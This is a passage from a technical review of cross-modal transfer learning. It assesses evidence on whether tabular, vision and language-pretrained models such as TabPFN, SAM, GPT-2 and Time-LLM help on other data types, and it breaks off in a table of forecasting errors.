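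Here $q_\theta$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label of an unlabelled row, given the labelled rows, and the average runs over all the artificial tables. After training, a user can supply a real table, and the network fills in the missing labels in one pass without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. TabPFN predicts a distribution of values, which is useful where repeated measurements of one compound disagree (*Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models*, 2026).

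The method needs no fine-tuning, so it suits small data sets. An untrained network used this way could do little more than guess, so nearly all of the accuracy above chance comes from pretraining.

*Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested the third version of TabPFN on data that people do not usually call tables. For handwritten digits, each row held the 784 pixel values of one image. With one example of each digit, TabPFN got 22.5% right, against 10% for guessing. With 2,000 of each, it got 98.6%. At every training-set size, it beat LightGBM, a decision-tree method trained on the same images, but lost to a simple convolutional network, which processes neighbouring pixels together. The convolutional network's lead was widest when examples were few.

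This last result goes against the expectation that pretraining matters most when labels are scarce. TabPFN treats columns as unordered, so it would do about as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way. The convolutional network is not pretrained, but it is built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, and with a handful of images that assumption helped more than pretraining on tables.

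TabPFN did poorly on photographs. On 100 classes of small colour pictures, its accuracy rose from 1.4% with one example per class to 11.2% with 100. Its default settings left out about half of the 12,288 pixel values, but compressing them to 200 numbers so that it could use them all added only about 2 percentage points. Nakerst and colleagues attribute TabPFN's successes elsewhere to the causal structure of the artificial tables it was pretrained on. They did not test a model pretrained on tables without that structure, so this explanation remains a guess.

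Eremeev, Bazhenov and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Tabular Foundation Models into Graph Foundation Models*, had more success by converting graphs into tables first. They turned each item in a graph into a table row and added columns for the average, highest and lowest values among its neighbours, its number of links and its position in the graph. They then gave the table to TabPFN or LimiX, a similar model. On eight graphs with 10% of the items labelled, LimiX without any weight changes had a better average rank than four graph networks the team had carefully tuned. With fine-tuning, it had the best score on six of the eight.

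Because the added columns alone might explain the table models' lead, Eremeev and colleagues gave the same columns to the graph networks. On tolokers-2, a network of crowdsourcing workers, the best ordinary graph network scored 57.4, the best one with the extra columns 59.6, and LimiX without fine-tuning 61.6. About half of LimiX's lead over the ordinary network therefore came from the columns. On twitch-views, an online social network, a graph network with the columns scored 77.1 and beat the fine-tuned LimiX at 74.9. The study did not test the table models with random weights, so for the fine-tuned results it cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture.

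On the molecular data with 32 labels, *Feature Selection for Tabular Foundation Models* found that averaging TabPFN's rankings with those of a conventional model of chemical structure worked better than using either model alone. TabPFN had a weight of only a quarter in the main combination. Its general knowledge of tables supplemented knowledge of chemistry without replacing it.

### Moving a photograph model to other sensors

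Another approach is to keep real pretraining data and choose a closely related target. *SimCMF* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in photographs and was trained on 11 million of them, to sensors with few labelled images. The scores are the average overlap between the predicted and true outlines, as a percentage of the area covered by either. HHA re-encodes depth images as three channels, including height above the ground.

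| Sensor | Images in the data set | Random weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 5,551 | 32.1 | 57.3 |
| Polarisation | 4,511 | 25.4 | 72.7 |
| Depth | 1,449 | 22.4 | 45.1 |
| HHA | 1,449 | 22.9 | 44.0 |
| Near-infrared | 477 | 8.0 | 50.4 |

The average rises from 22.2 to 53.9. These gains are far larger than anything in Pangaea's results, and the control has the same architecture and a separately chosen learning rate. It is still a weak baseline, because SAM's transformer has about 94 million weights, far too many for a few thousand images, and the comparison includes no small network designed for each sensor. Both versions trained for 50 passes through the data. The random-weights network stopped improving halfway through on the polarisation images, but the schedule halved the learning rate every ten passes, and He and colleagues found with their detectors that such a plateau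 can be misleading.

A polarisation image has nine channels, but SAM's input layer accepts three. When Lei and colleagues replaced that layer with a new, randomly initialised one, the pretrained model scored 58.9 on polarisation. They then kept SAM's own input layer frozen and put two small trainable layers in front of it to convert nine channels to three, which raised the score to 72.7. Part of what transferred was therefore SAM's input layer, which processes small patches of an image and would be of little use for a table or a sentence.

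All five sensors produce pictures of ordinary scenes, where objects have edges and occupy connected areas, so they count as new modalities only in a narrow sense. The unmodified SAM scored 49.0 on ordinary photographs of the scenes in the depth data, better than the adapted model's 45.1 on the depth images. The adapted model is useful mainly when no photograph exists or when it can use both the photograph and the depth image, which raised the score to 57.7.

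### Whether the benefit shrinks as data grow

We cannot tell from Pangaea's published results how the amount of data affects transfer, because its scientific tasks differ in far more than size. Lei and colleagues tested this more directly by training on random fractions of the 3,207 polarisation images. Both columns of scores come from training that could change every weight.

| Training images | Random weights | Pretrained | Gap in points |
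|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (1%) | 11.0 | 52.5 | 41.5 |
| 160 (5%) | 11.1 | 58.4 | 47.3 |
| 321 (10%) | 11.7 | 60.5 | 48.8 |
| 641 (20%) | 12.2 | 62.3 | 50.2 |
| 1,604 (50%) | 22.1 | 68.0 | 45.9 |
| 3,207 (100%) | 25.4 | 69.2 | 43.8 |

The gap between the pretrained and random-weights networks widens up to 641 images and then narrows. Up to that point, the random-weights network had hardly learned anything. The ratio of the pretrained network's score to the other's falls from about five to 2.7. The smallest sizes are also unfair to the random-weights network, since 50 passes through 32 images in groups of four give only 400 weight updates, against about 40,000 for the full set of 3,207. The benefit of pretraining is clearly shrinking by the end, but it is still large with the full set. The network pretrained on photographs scored higher with 32 polarisation images than the random-weights network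 did with all 3,207.

The benefit did disappear with a simpler task and a better-suited comparison model. Nakerst and colleagues tested TabPFN on telling French words from German ones using only a number for each letter. It beat LightGBM with up to 100 words per language, but LightGBM was ahead from 500 words. At 10,000 words per language, LightGBM led by about 3 points, with TabPFN at 88.2%. The researchers repeated the test at each size with ten different samples of words.

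The amount of labelled data used in a test can decide a paper's conclusion about graph models. Eremeev and colleagues tested six earlier pretrained graph models, whose developers had often reported beating ordinary graph networks. With 10% of the items labelled, the six did much worse than networks trained from random weights on almost every data set. On one art-sharing network, for example, they scored between 12.8 and 20.4, while the networks trained from random weights scored between 44.9 and 46.4. Eremeev and colleagues suggest that the earlier results differed because some of the comparisons used only a few labels per class and their graph networks lacked standard improvements.

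Scarce data also affect how much of a pretrained network should change. Lei and colleagues froze SAM's weights and trained small added parts with about 4% as many parameters. This scored better than training everything at all six sizes. Eremeev and colleagues found that fine-tuning every weight of LimiX improved its score on seven of eight graphs. On the smallest, tolokers-2, which has about 1,200 labelled items, the score fell from 61.6 to 59.8.

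## Reusing language-trained weights for images and other data

Text has more training data and larger pretrained networks than any other modality. If a language model's weights were useful beyond text, researchers could start most projects from one of these networks and skip pretraining on the new modality. This is harder than adapting a photograph model to thermal images, where Lei and colleagues could keep the old input layer and every input was still a picture. With a language model, any benefit has to come from the blocks after the input layer.

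### A frozen language model on seven tasks

In an influential early test in 2021, Lu and colleagues tried their frozen GPT-2 on seven classification tasks:

- bit memory, in which the network sees five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and has to restore it
- bit XOR, the position-by-position comparison of two short bit strings
- ListOps, in which it works out the value of a nested expression, such as the largest of several numbers
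- handwritten digits
- CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes
- the same photographs in grey, one pixel at a time
- proteins, which it sorts into 1,195 types of fold

They compared GPT-2 with four other frozen backbones. One was a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and another was a transformer pretrained only on the bit memory task. The other two had random weights, one at GPT-2's default starting scale and the other with the mean and standard deviation of the trained GPT-2's weights in each layer. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

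| Frozen backbone | Bit memory | Bit XOR | ListOps | Digits | Photographs | Photographs by pixel | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on text | 100 | 100 | 38.4 | 98.0 | 68.2 | 38.6 | 12.7 |
| Vision Transformer | 100 | 100 | 37.4 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 7.5 |
| Trained on bit memory | 100 | 100 | 35.4 | 97.8 | 62.6 | 36.7 | 7.8 |
| Random, trained GPT-2's scale | 100 | 100 | 37.4 | 97.2 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 11.0 |
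| Random, default scale | 75.8 | 100 | 34.3 | 91.7 | 61.7 | 36.1 | 9.3 |

GPT-2 beats the default random weights by 2.5 to 24.2 points on six of the tasks. The largest gain, on bit memory, is the least interesting because random weights with the same scale as the trained GPT-2's scored 100%. The default random network did little better than the roughly 75% that a network would get by copying the visible half of the bits in the damaged string and guessing the rest.

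Matching the scale of the random starting weights to GPT-2's recovered 87% of the gain on digits, about three-quarters on ListOps and half on proteins. On both photograph tasks it made the network worse than the default scale. Compared with the better of the two random starts, GPT-2's advantage is 1.0 point on ListOps, 0.8 on digits and 1.7 on proteins, but 6.5 on photographs and 2.5 on the pixel version. Except on the photographs, much of the apparent transfer of knowledge from text was therefore an effect of numerical scale. On the photographs, pretraining on images helped more than pretraining on text.

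The trainable parts around the backbone also accounted for much of the accuracy. With random frozen layers, training only the output layer gave 20% accuracy on the photographs. Also training the scaling terms raised this to 46%, adding the input layer raised it to 56%, and adding the position vectors raised it to 62%. The same steps took GPT-2 from 25% to 68%. The few extra weights that Lu and colleagues trained thus added over 40 points with either backbone, far more than the gap between the two backbones.

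With its language-trained weights, GPT-2 needed about a quarter as many training steps as a network with the default random initialisation on bit memory and digits, a third as many on ListOps and a fortieth as many on bit XOR. It was no faster on photographs or proteins.

In the paper's headline comparison on the photographs, frozen GPT-2 scored 72.1% and a fully trained transformer scored 70.3%. This GPT-2 had 36 layers and 774 million weights, while the fully trained transformer had three layers. The 12-layer GPT-2 in the table scored below the fully trained transformer. A frozen random network with 36 layers scored 65.7%, so language training improved the larger GPT-2's score by 6.4 points, about the same gain as for the smaller one.

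Training part of the backbone worked better than freezing all of it. Accuracy on the photographs rose to 76.6% when the researchers also trained the feedforward layers, and to 80.0% when they trained the last attention layer as well. Training everything gave only 32.9%, but they had kept the learning rate they used for the frozen model, which they acknowledge was not ideal.

### ORCA: preparing the input layer before fine-tuning

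ORCA, a method from 2023, trains the whole backbone but prepares the new input layer first. It has three stages:

1. The user chooses a pretrained transformer and gives it new input and output layers that fit the target data.
2. The input layer trains alone until the vectors it makes from the target data resemble, as a group, the vectors of a reference data set in the backbone's own modality. For a language model, the reference set is a collection of labelled sentences.
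3. The input layer, backbone and output layer all train on the target task.

The second stage minimises the optimal transport dataset distance, roughly the least effort needed to move one set of labelled vectors onto another. A backbone should work best on input that resembles its training data. ORCA's developers credited this stage with the method's success and reported that accuracy after fine-tuning rose as the distance fell.

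García-de-Herreros, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *What explains the success of cross-modal fine-tuning with ORCA?*, tested that explanation on six data sets. They gave an image transformer the three made up of matrices: muscle signals from hand movements, small photographs and simulated fluid flow. They gave the language model RoBERTa the three made up of sequences: satellite measurements over time, DNA and heart recordings.

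Skipping the alignment stage made no difference on the three matrix tasks. It hurt performance on the sequence tasks, but a reference set of randomly generated vectors worked as well as real sentences, so the stage can't be helping by making the data resemble language. It more likely helps by giving the new layer a reasonable starting point before the whole network begins to change. On four of the six tasks, longer alignment could make the final result worse.

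On all three sequence tasks, García-de-Herreros and colleagues got much worse results when they froze RoBERTa and trained only the layers around it, but freezing the input layer after its alignment did little harm. This seems to conflict with the success of frozen GPT-2, but Lu and colleagues also trained the scaling terms inside the backbone, which were among the most useful parts to train.

García-de-Herreros and colleagues tested whether language pretraining was needed by comparing the full RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion tokens, with versions trained on 1 billion, 100 million, 10 million and no tokens. On the satellite data all five did equally well, so an earlier success on that data would not have been evidence of transfer. On DNA, only the full model clearly beat the untrained one. On heart recordings, even a little pretraining helped, and the full model was clearly best.

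The DNA and heart results are good evidence that weights trained on text can help with other kinds of data. It is less clear what the weights contribute. García-de-Herreros and colleagues think the network may carry over knowledge, but they find it just as plausible that training on enough tokens gives it a good general starting point. They also warn against extending their results beyond RoBERTa-type models and these few data sets.

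### Adding weights from an unrelated model

Multimodal Pathway, the 2024 method of Zhang and colleagues, doesn't replace the target network's weights. It adds to them. Take a transformer for images and an auxiliary transformer of the same shape that has learned from, say, point clouds. Each linear layer in the image network has a weight matrix $W$, and the matching layer in the auxiliary network has a matrix $W'$. The combined layer computes

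$$y = x\,(W + \lambda W')$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $\lambda$ is a single number that starts at 0. At the start of training, the network therefore behaves exactly as it would without the auxiliary weights. Training can then adjust $W$, $W'$ and $\lambda$. Afterwards the user stores the sum as one matrix, so the finished network is no larger than an ordinary one.

The effect of the extra matrix is easiest to see under plain gradient descent. Let $G$ be the gradient of the error with respect to the combined matrix and $\eta$ the step size. An ordinary layer would change by $-\eta G$ in one step. The combined matrix changes by approximately

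$$-\eta\left[(1+\lambda^2)\,G + \langle G, W'\rangle\, W'\right]$$

where $\langle G, W'\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The last term lets the layer move in the direction of the auxiliary weights as a whole. This should help if those weights hold a pattern that suits the target data. But the extra matrix also changes how the network trains, whatever it contains, so a fair test needs a control in which $W'$ is random.

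Zhang and colleagues tested images, video, point clouds and audio, but not text. Starting from an image network pretrained on photographs, they raised ImageNet accuracy from 83.3% to 83.6% with a video model, 83.7% with an audio model and 83.9% with a point-cloud model. The gain was much larger when the image network started from random weights, with the point-cloud model raising accuracy from 76.5% to 81.9%.

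Their nearest substitute for an untrained auxiliary model is a point-cloud model that had received only part of its pretraining.

| Auxiliary point-cloud model | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3 |
| 20 passes through its data | 83.55 |
| 220 passes | 83.69 |
| 300 passes | 83.93 |
| 300 passes, blocks in reverse order | 83.61 |

More pretraining helped, and each improvement was larger than the standard error of 0.04 points. But about 40% of the gain was already present after 20 passes, and about half remained when the researchers connected the auxiliary blocks in the wrong order. They argue that if better starting weights explained the gain, the model with 20 passes would score close to "random initialization", which they put at 81.9%. However, that figure comes from the experiment in which the *image* network started from random weights and the auxiliary model was fully pretrained,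 so it does not show how an untrained auxiliary model would perform.

The choice of auxiliary modality often made little difference. On a task of labelling the parts of three-dimensional objects, video, image and audio models all raised one score from 84.2 to 85.6 and the other from 86.1 to 87.5. On video recognition, the three auxiliary models raised accuracy from 81.5% to 82.2% or 82.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to a general ability to build higher-level patterns from lower-level ones, which any modality could teach. The extra matrix could explain the gains equally well, since it doubles the number of weights in training from 86.3 million to 172.6 million.

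One experiment supports their view more directly. When they trained only the classifier and the values of $\lambda$, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 67.8%, so the fixed auxiliary weights helped somewhat without further training.

### Image classifiers that start from GPT-2 or Llama

Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, made the more direct comparison. They gave a language model a new input layer for image patches and trained all its weights on labelled photographs. They did the same with an identical network that started from random weights. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The scores are test accuracies.

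| Network | Data | Random weights | Language weights | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | CIFAR-10 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 | CIFAR-100 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 | ImageNet | 66.5 | 68.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CIFAR-10 | 79.7 | 89.4 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CIFAR-100 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ImageNet | 64.0 | 67.7 | 3.7 |

Starting from language weights gave better results than starting from random weights in all six comparisons. The gains were far larger with Llama than with GPT-2, but much of Llama's gain came from a weak baseline. Llama is the larger network, yet from random weights it scored below GPT-2 on all three data sets. On CIFAR-100, both versions of Llama classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, but the one from random weights got only 49.3% of new images right. It had badly overfitted the 50,000 training images, and the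 language weights made this less severe. A practitioner without language weights would choose GPT-2, which scored 58.0% from random weights. Llama with language weights scored 6.7 points higher than that.

On ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many images, Llama's gain is 3.7 points. Luo and Shen had limited computing resources, so they trained Llama for only 50 passes through the data and GPT-2 for 150. By the end, GPT-2 classified only 56.4% of the training images correctly when it started from random weights and 59.2% when it started from language weights, so neither version had fitted its data closely. With longer training, the networks that started from random weights might still catch up, as He and colleagues' detectors did. The scores are also low for the task, since the Vision Transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained from random weights reached 76.5%.

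The language weights also helped with tasks beyond image classification. Luo and Shen initialised the transformer that follows a convolutional image network in an object detector with GPT-2's weights, and average precision rose from 36.2 to 38.3. In a model that labels every pixel, the overlap score rose from 37.8 to 38.5 on one data set and from 44.9 to 46.7 on another.

They also tested how much of GPT-2 needs retraining. With only the first five of its 24 layers trained, it scored 59.7% on CIFAR-100, close to the 60.4% from training all of them. To credit the language training for this result, they would have needed to repeat the test with random weights in the frozen layers, because the five trained layers may account for most of the accuracy.

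Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with BERT in *Better Together*, which is mostly about training on several modalities together. They passed ImageNet images through a new input layer, BERT's transformer blocks and a small classifier. BERT stayed frozen throughout in one version, while in the other it was frozen for the first 2,000 steps so the new layers could adapt to it, then trained along with them. Both versions gave better results than training from scratch.

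Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the "semantic knowledge" of language models. Their comparison can't separate the effect of that knowledge from that of the weights' scale, because it doesn't include random weights matched to BERT's statistics. They show the results only in a chart, without stating the accuracies, so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of Luo and Shen's result than for its size.

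### Random labels as a bridge

Luo and Shen's main proposal is an extra training stage between language pretraining and the image task. They had found that GPT-2 contains many more extreme weights than networks trained on images, and they wanted to adapt it to images without needing labelled ones. In this "bridge" stage, they give every training image a random label and train the network to predict these labels. They then discard the output layer and train a new one on real labels.

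It is not obvious why this would teach a network anything. Luo and Shen build on earlier work on random labels and argue that, since the labels carry no information, the only structure left to learn is in the images. Suppose we describe each image patch by its values along the principal axes of the data, which are directions in which the values are uncorrelated. For data with a symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve, flipping the sign along one axis changes nothing overall. It doesn't change the distribution of random starting weights either, and the labels have no connection with the patches. Training therefore has no reason to prefer one sign to the other. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ are a first-layer neuron's weights along two axes, then on average

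$$\mathbb{E}[w_i w_j] = \mathbb{E}[(-w_i)\,w_j] = -\mathbb{E}[w_i w_j]$$

which is possible only if the average is zero. The first layer's weights thus end up uncorrelated along the same axes as the data. In practice, axes along which the images vary more tend to get larger weights, so the layer comes to match the images.

This argument may explain why a bridge stage helps, but not why *language* weights would. It applies to the first layer, which in these networks is a new layer for image patches that starts from random weights in either case.

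The largest gains in the paper come from the bridge stage itself. These are accuracies on the random labels of the training images.

| Data | Random weights | Language weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.2 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 94.2 | 95.3 |
| ImageNet | 53.7 | 56.4 |

Because the labels are random, a network can only get them right by memorising the images, so the table measures memorisation. Even as a measure of memorisation, the 59.7-point gap on CIFAR-10 is doubtful, because the same network with random weights memorised 94.2% of TinyImageNet, a larger set with more classes. Its low figure on CIFAR-10 looks like the result of a training run that went badly. Luo and Shen repeated the comparison with language models of 8 and 14 billion parameters and found smaller gains, again in training accuracy.

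How well a network memorises its training labels is a poor guide to its accuracy on new images, as an experiment with partly random labels shows. When 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the network with random starting weights matched 75.4% of the training labels, about the share that were correct. The network with language weights matched 97.9%, so it had memorised nearly all the incorrect labels. Luo and Shen describe this as robustness to noise. On test images, the network with language weights was 0.9 percentage points more accurate.

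Test accuracy after training on entirely random CIFAR-10 labels was also oddly low, at 2.5% starting from random weights and 6.3% starting from language weights. With ten classes, meaningless labels should give about 10%. One possible cause is that the program always replaced the true label with a wrong one. The labels would then have contained some information about the true classes, and the bridge stage would not have been label-free. This remains a guess because the CIFAR-100 scores were close to chance.

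### What the linear probe found

A better test of the bridge stage is a linear probe, a single linear layer trained on a frozen network's outputs to find out what information they contain. Luo and Shen ran the bridge stage on TinyImageNet, froze the networks, and trained probes on the real labels of the two CIFAR datasets. The test accuracies are below.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
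| No bridge stage | 62.7 | 35.0 |
| Bridge stage from random weights | 74.2 | 49.1 |
| Bridge stage from language weights | 82.3 | 56.3 |

The paper's summary reports gains over the first row of 19.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.3 on CIFAR-100, which combine the effects of the bridge stage and the language weights. The bridge stage alone adds 11.5 and 14.1 points. The right control for the language weights is the middle row, which has the bridge stage without them. Compared with that row, the weights add 8.1 and 7.2 points. This gain is still substantial, and it is the best evidence in the paper that the weights help with more than memorisation.

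The size of the effect is hard to estimate because the CIFAR-100 figures vary widely. In a separate test of training settings, the network scored 17.4% without the bridge and 35.0% with it. In a third comparison, which used 100 ImageNet classes for the bridge stage, it scored 33.4%. Some of the variation may come from using different images in the bridge stage, but Luo and Shen don't explain it.

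The third comparison also included the same backbone trained with three established methods of learning from unlabelled images, which reached 26.2% to 32.2%. The best of these, which trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated, was only 1.2 points behind the bridge stage. DINO, a network trained for much longer on unlabelled images, reached 62.2%. Its backbone and training recipe are different, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of language pretraining, but it shows that anyone who can download a good vision model has little reason to start from GPT-2.

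### Whether the weights have to come from language

An appendix to the paper replaces GPT-2 with Chronos-T5, a forecaster pretrained on time series. The language weights were more accurate on the training images, but the time-series weights were more accurate on the test images in two of the three data sets. Luo and Shen nonetheless conclude that language weights are better for images.

| Test data | GPT-2, trained on text | Chronos-T5, trained on time series |
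|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 76.2 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 58.1 |

The two networks also differ in architecture, and there is no Chronos-T5 with random weights for comparison, so the table can't show which kind of pretraining helps more. It does weaken the idea that the benefit comes from something particular to language, such as knowledge of the objects in the pictures, because a network trained only on series of numbers can't have that knowledge.

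Generic structure in the weights can help even without a large pretrained model. *Procedural Core* (2026) initialises a larger transformer with weights from a small auxiliary model whose middle blocks are all the same. The method was designed for images but was also tested on a language model of 124 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or computer code. Averaged over three runs, this model reached a lower error than one that started from default random weights. Beating default random weights therefore needn't mean that knowledge has crossed between modalities.

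Evidence also differs on whether starting from language-trained weights helps an image encoder, the part of a chat model that processes pictures. Luo and Shen replaced the image encoder of LLaVA, an open chat model that accepts images, with GPT-2. On four tests in each of three versions of LLaVA, language-trained weights scored higher than random weights in all twelve comparisons, by 0.6 to 7.4 points. In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained image encoders to write captions, using 8 billion image–caption samples. Their controlled comparison suggested that starting from a language model does not necessarily help a standalone image encoder.

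Differences in the amount and kind of training could explain why these results differ. In the LLaVA experiments, GPT-2 was trained on far fewer than 8 billion images, so its starting weights still had a large influence at the end of training. An encoder trained to write billions of captions has time to move far from its starting weights, and it learns language from the captions anyway.

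## Time-series forecasting: does the language model matter?

Researchers have argued more about forecasting than about any other use of language-trained weights. A sentence and a series of measurements are both ordered sequences, and a language model learns to predict what comes next, so some of what it learns might carry over to numbers. In 2023 and 2024, several groups reported strong forecasts from systems built around GPT-2 or Meta's LLaMA models. Critics then removed the language models from these systems and got much the same errors. Defenders replied with far more data and with test sets that the systems had never seen. The two sides ran different experiments, so their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

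### How a language model receives numbers

The simplest method is to write the series as a string of digits and have a language model continue it. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*. Without training on these series, the models did about as well as specialised forecasters that were trained on them, and sometimes better. The method is sensitive to how the tokeniser splits numbers, which is one reason GPT-4 could do worse than GPT-3.

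Later tests were less favourable. Park, Lee and colleagues found in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* that a little noise in the input can make a language model's forecasts fail. When Roger and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, time series as text, its error in predicting the next value was about 18 times that of ARIMA, a classical statistical method.

Most of the disputed systems pass the series through a new input layer instead of writing it as digits. OneFitsAll normalises the series, cuts it into patches and passes each patch through a trained linear layer, which produces a vector of GPT-2's input width. GPT-2's attention and feedforward layers stay frozen, and a final linear layer turns its output into a forecast.

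*Time-LLM* (2023) adds a step meant to make the patches look more like language. In outline, it replaces each patch vector $x$ with a mixture of vectors $d_k$ derived from the language model's word table:

$$\tilde{x} = \sum_k a_k(x)\, d_k$$

The weights $a_k(x)$ depend on the patch and sum to one. A frozen LLaMA receives these mixtures after a written prompt that describes the data and gives some statistics. According to the paper, language models adapted in this way can outperform specialised forecasters.

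Roger and colleagues normalised each window of 512 readings and sorted the readings into 1,024 equal bins covering −5 to 5 standard deviations. A reading two standard deviations above the mean falls into bin 716, counting from 0. The program looks up row 716 of the word table, which held the vector of an unrelated word piece before fine-tuning. The output layer gives a probability for each bin, so the model forecasts a range of possible futures instead of just one.

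### Taking the language model out

Tan and colleagues applied the removal control to OneFitsAll, Time-LLM and CALF, which adapts GPT-2 with LoRA. They either removed the language model or replaced it with one attention layer or one transformer block, and tested every version on 13 data sets. The table gives mean squared errors for three of these, averaged over several forecast lengths. ETTh1 contains hourly records from an electricity transformer.

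| System | Data | Language model | Nothing | Attention layer | Transformer block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.422 | 0.429 |
| Time-LLM | Weather | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.224 | 0.226 |
| Time-LLM | Electricity | 0.164 | 0.171 | 0.167 | 0.161 |
| CALF | ETTh1 | 0.431 | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.430 |
| CALF | Weather | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.258 | 0.255 |
| CALF | Electricity | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.172 |
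| OneFitsAll | ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.465 | 0.525 |
| OneFitsAll | Weather | 0.226 | 0.245 | 0.226 | 0.228 |
| OneFitsAll | Electricity | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.157 |

Most of the differences are a few per cent, and no version wins consistently. Tan and colleagues tested each system on 13 data sets with two error measures, giving 26 comparisons. A replacement beat the language model in all 26 for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

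These counts exaggerate the case against the language model because they compare it with the best of three versions without it. If all four versions were equally good, the best of those three would still win about 19.5 of the 26 comparisons by chance, which matches the OneFitsAll result. A fairer count compares the language model only with the version that removes it without a replacement.

| | Time-LLM | CALF | OneFitsAll |
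|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won without the language model | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Comparisons won with it | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Ties | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Minutes to train on Weather, with the language model | 3,003 | 12 | 152 |
| Minutes to train on Weather, without it | 1.9 | 2.3 | 16 |

The systems did at least as well overall without a language model, and they needed far less computation. Time-LLM has 6.6 billion parameters and took about 50 hours to train on the Weather data set. With LLaMA removed, it has about 200,000 parameters and took two minutes. The full model also took 28 times as long to produce a forecast as the versions without LLaMA. A language model would need to cut errors substantially to justify the extra computation, and on these data sets it did not.

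Tan and colleagues also tested CALF with random weights in place of GPT-2's pretrained ones. When the backbone could adapt, random weights did better in nine of 16 comparisons, across eight data sets and two measures, and pretrained weights in seven. When the backbone was frozen, pretrained weights did better in 14 of 16, though often by less than 1%. Tan and colleagues counted only which of the four set-ups did best, so their count doesn't show this advantage for pretrained weights in a frozen backbone. The advantage agrees with other evidence that a frozen random backbone worsens forecasts.

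The language models gave no clear advantage even when training used only a tenth of the data. CALF did better without GPT-2 in 12 of 14 comparisons. Time-LLM was roughly level with its stripped-down version, at seven wins to six with one tie. Its scores in this test came from the original paper, which had reported lower errors than Tan and colleagues could reproduce, so this result probably overstates its performance.

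### More tasks, and a doubt about the test itself

Zheng, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis*, extended this criticism to four forecasters and three other tasks (filling gaps, classifying series and detecting anomalies). They compared each pretrained system with versions that replaced the language model's pretrained weights with random ones, replaced the model with a linear layer, an attention layer or a transformer block, or removed it entirely. In forecasting, the pretrained version had the lowest squared error in four of 32 comparisons, about as many as chance would give if all six versions were equally good. In classification, the average scores of the six versions of OneFitsAll across ten data sets ranged from 71.1% to 72.3%.

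Gap-filling was a partial exception. On ETTh1, OneFitsAll had an error of 0.068 with GPT-2 and 0.134 without it, but the error was 0.067 when GPT-2 had random weights, so the gain came from the architecture. On ETTm1, which has readings every 15 minutes, the error was 0.027 with pretrained weights and 0.042 with random ones, so language training may have helped there.

Zheng and colleagues also asked why matching series to language does so little. They plotted the time-series and word vectors in two dimensions and found that fine-tuning OneFitsAll's normalisation layers moved the time-series vectors to the same centre as the word vectors, but the two sets still differed in structure. They call this "pseudo-alignment". Two-dimensional plots distort distances between points, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the forecasting results.

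Their other diagnostic gives weaker evidence. The Durbin–Watson statistic measures whether a forecaster's errors at neighbouring steps are related. It is the sum of the squared changes from each error to the next, divided by the sum of the squared errors. Independent errors give a value near 2. On ETTh1, OneFitsAll scored 0.321 with GPT-2, 0.338 with a linear layer and 0.333 with neither. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the language model captures time dependence less well than the alternatives, but all three versions leave strongly related errors, and their scores are very close.

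Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability*, doubted whether small data sets could show if the language model matters. They froze three versions of GPT-2: one with its language weights, one pretrained on a large collection of time series, and one with diagonal weight matrices that passed the input through nearly unchanged. They trained new input and output layers for each on small public data sets, and all three forecast about equally well.

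This is a serious problem for the removal experiments. Even a backbone that certainly contained knowledge of time series showed no visible benefit from it, because the trainable layers around it could fit a small data set on their own. The same kind of experiment therefore cannot rule out that language pretraining helps.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the input and output layers on about 100 million time-series samples and tested the systems on seven other data sets without further training. The table shows mean squared errors. The two right-hand columns are for systems whose backbones were also trained on those samples.

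| Test data | Near-unchanged input, frozen | Language weights, frozen | Random start, trained | Language start, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.802 | 0.476 | 0.427 | 0.440 |
| ETTh2 | 0.381 | 0.273 | 0.291 | 0.290 |
| ETTm1 | 0.745 | 0.542 | 0.419 | 0.418 |
| ETTm2 | 0.323 | 0.209 | 0.220 | 0.222 |
| Traffic | 1.508 | 0.639 | 0.577 | 0.584 |
| Electricity | 0.921 | 0.263 | 0.233 | 0.236 |
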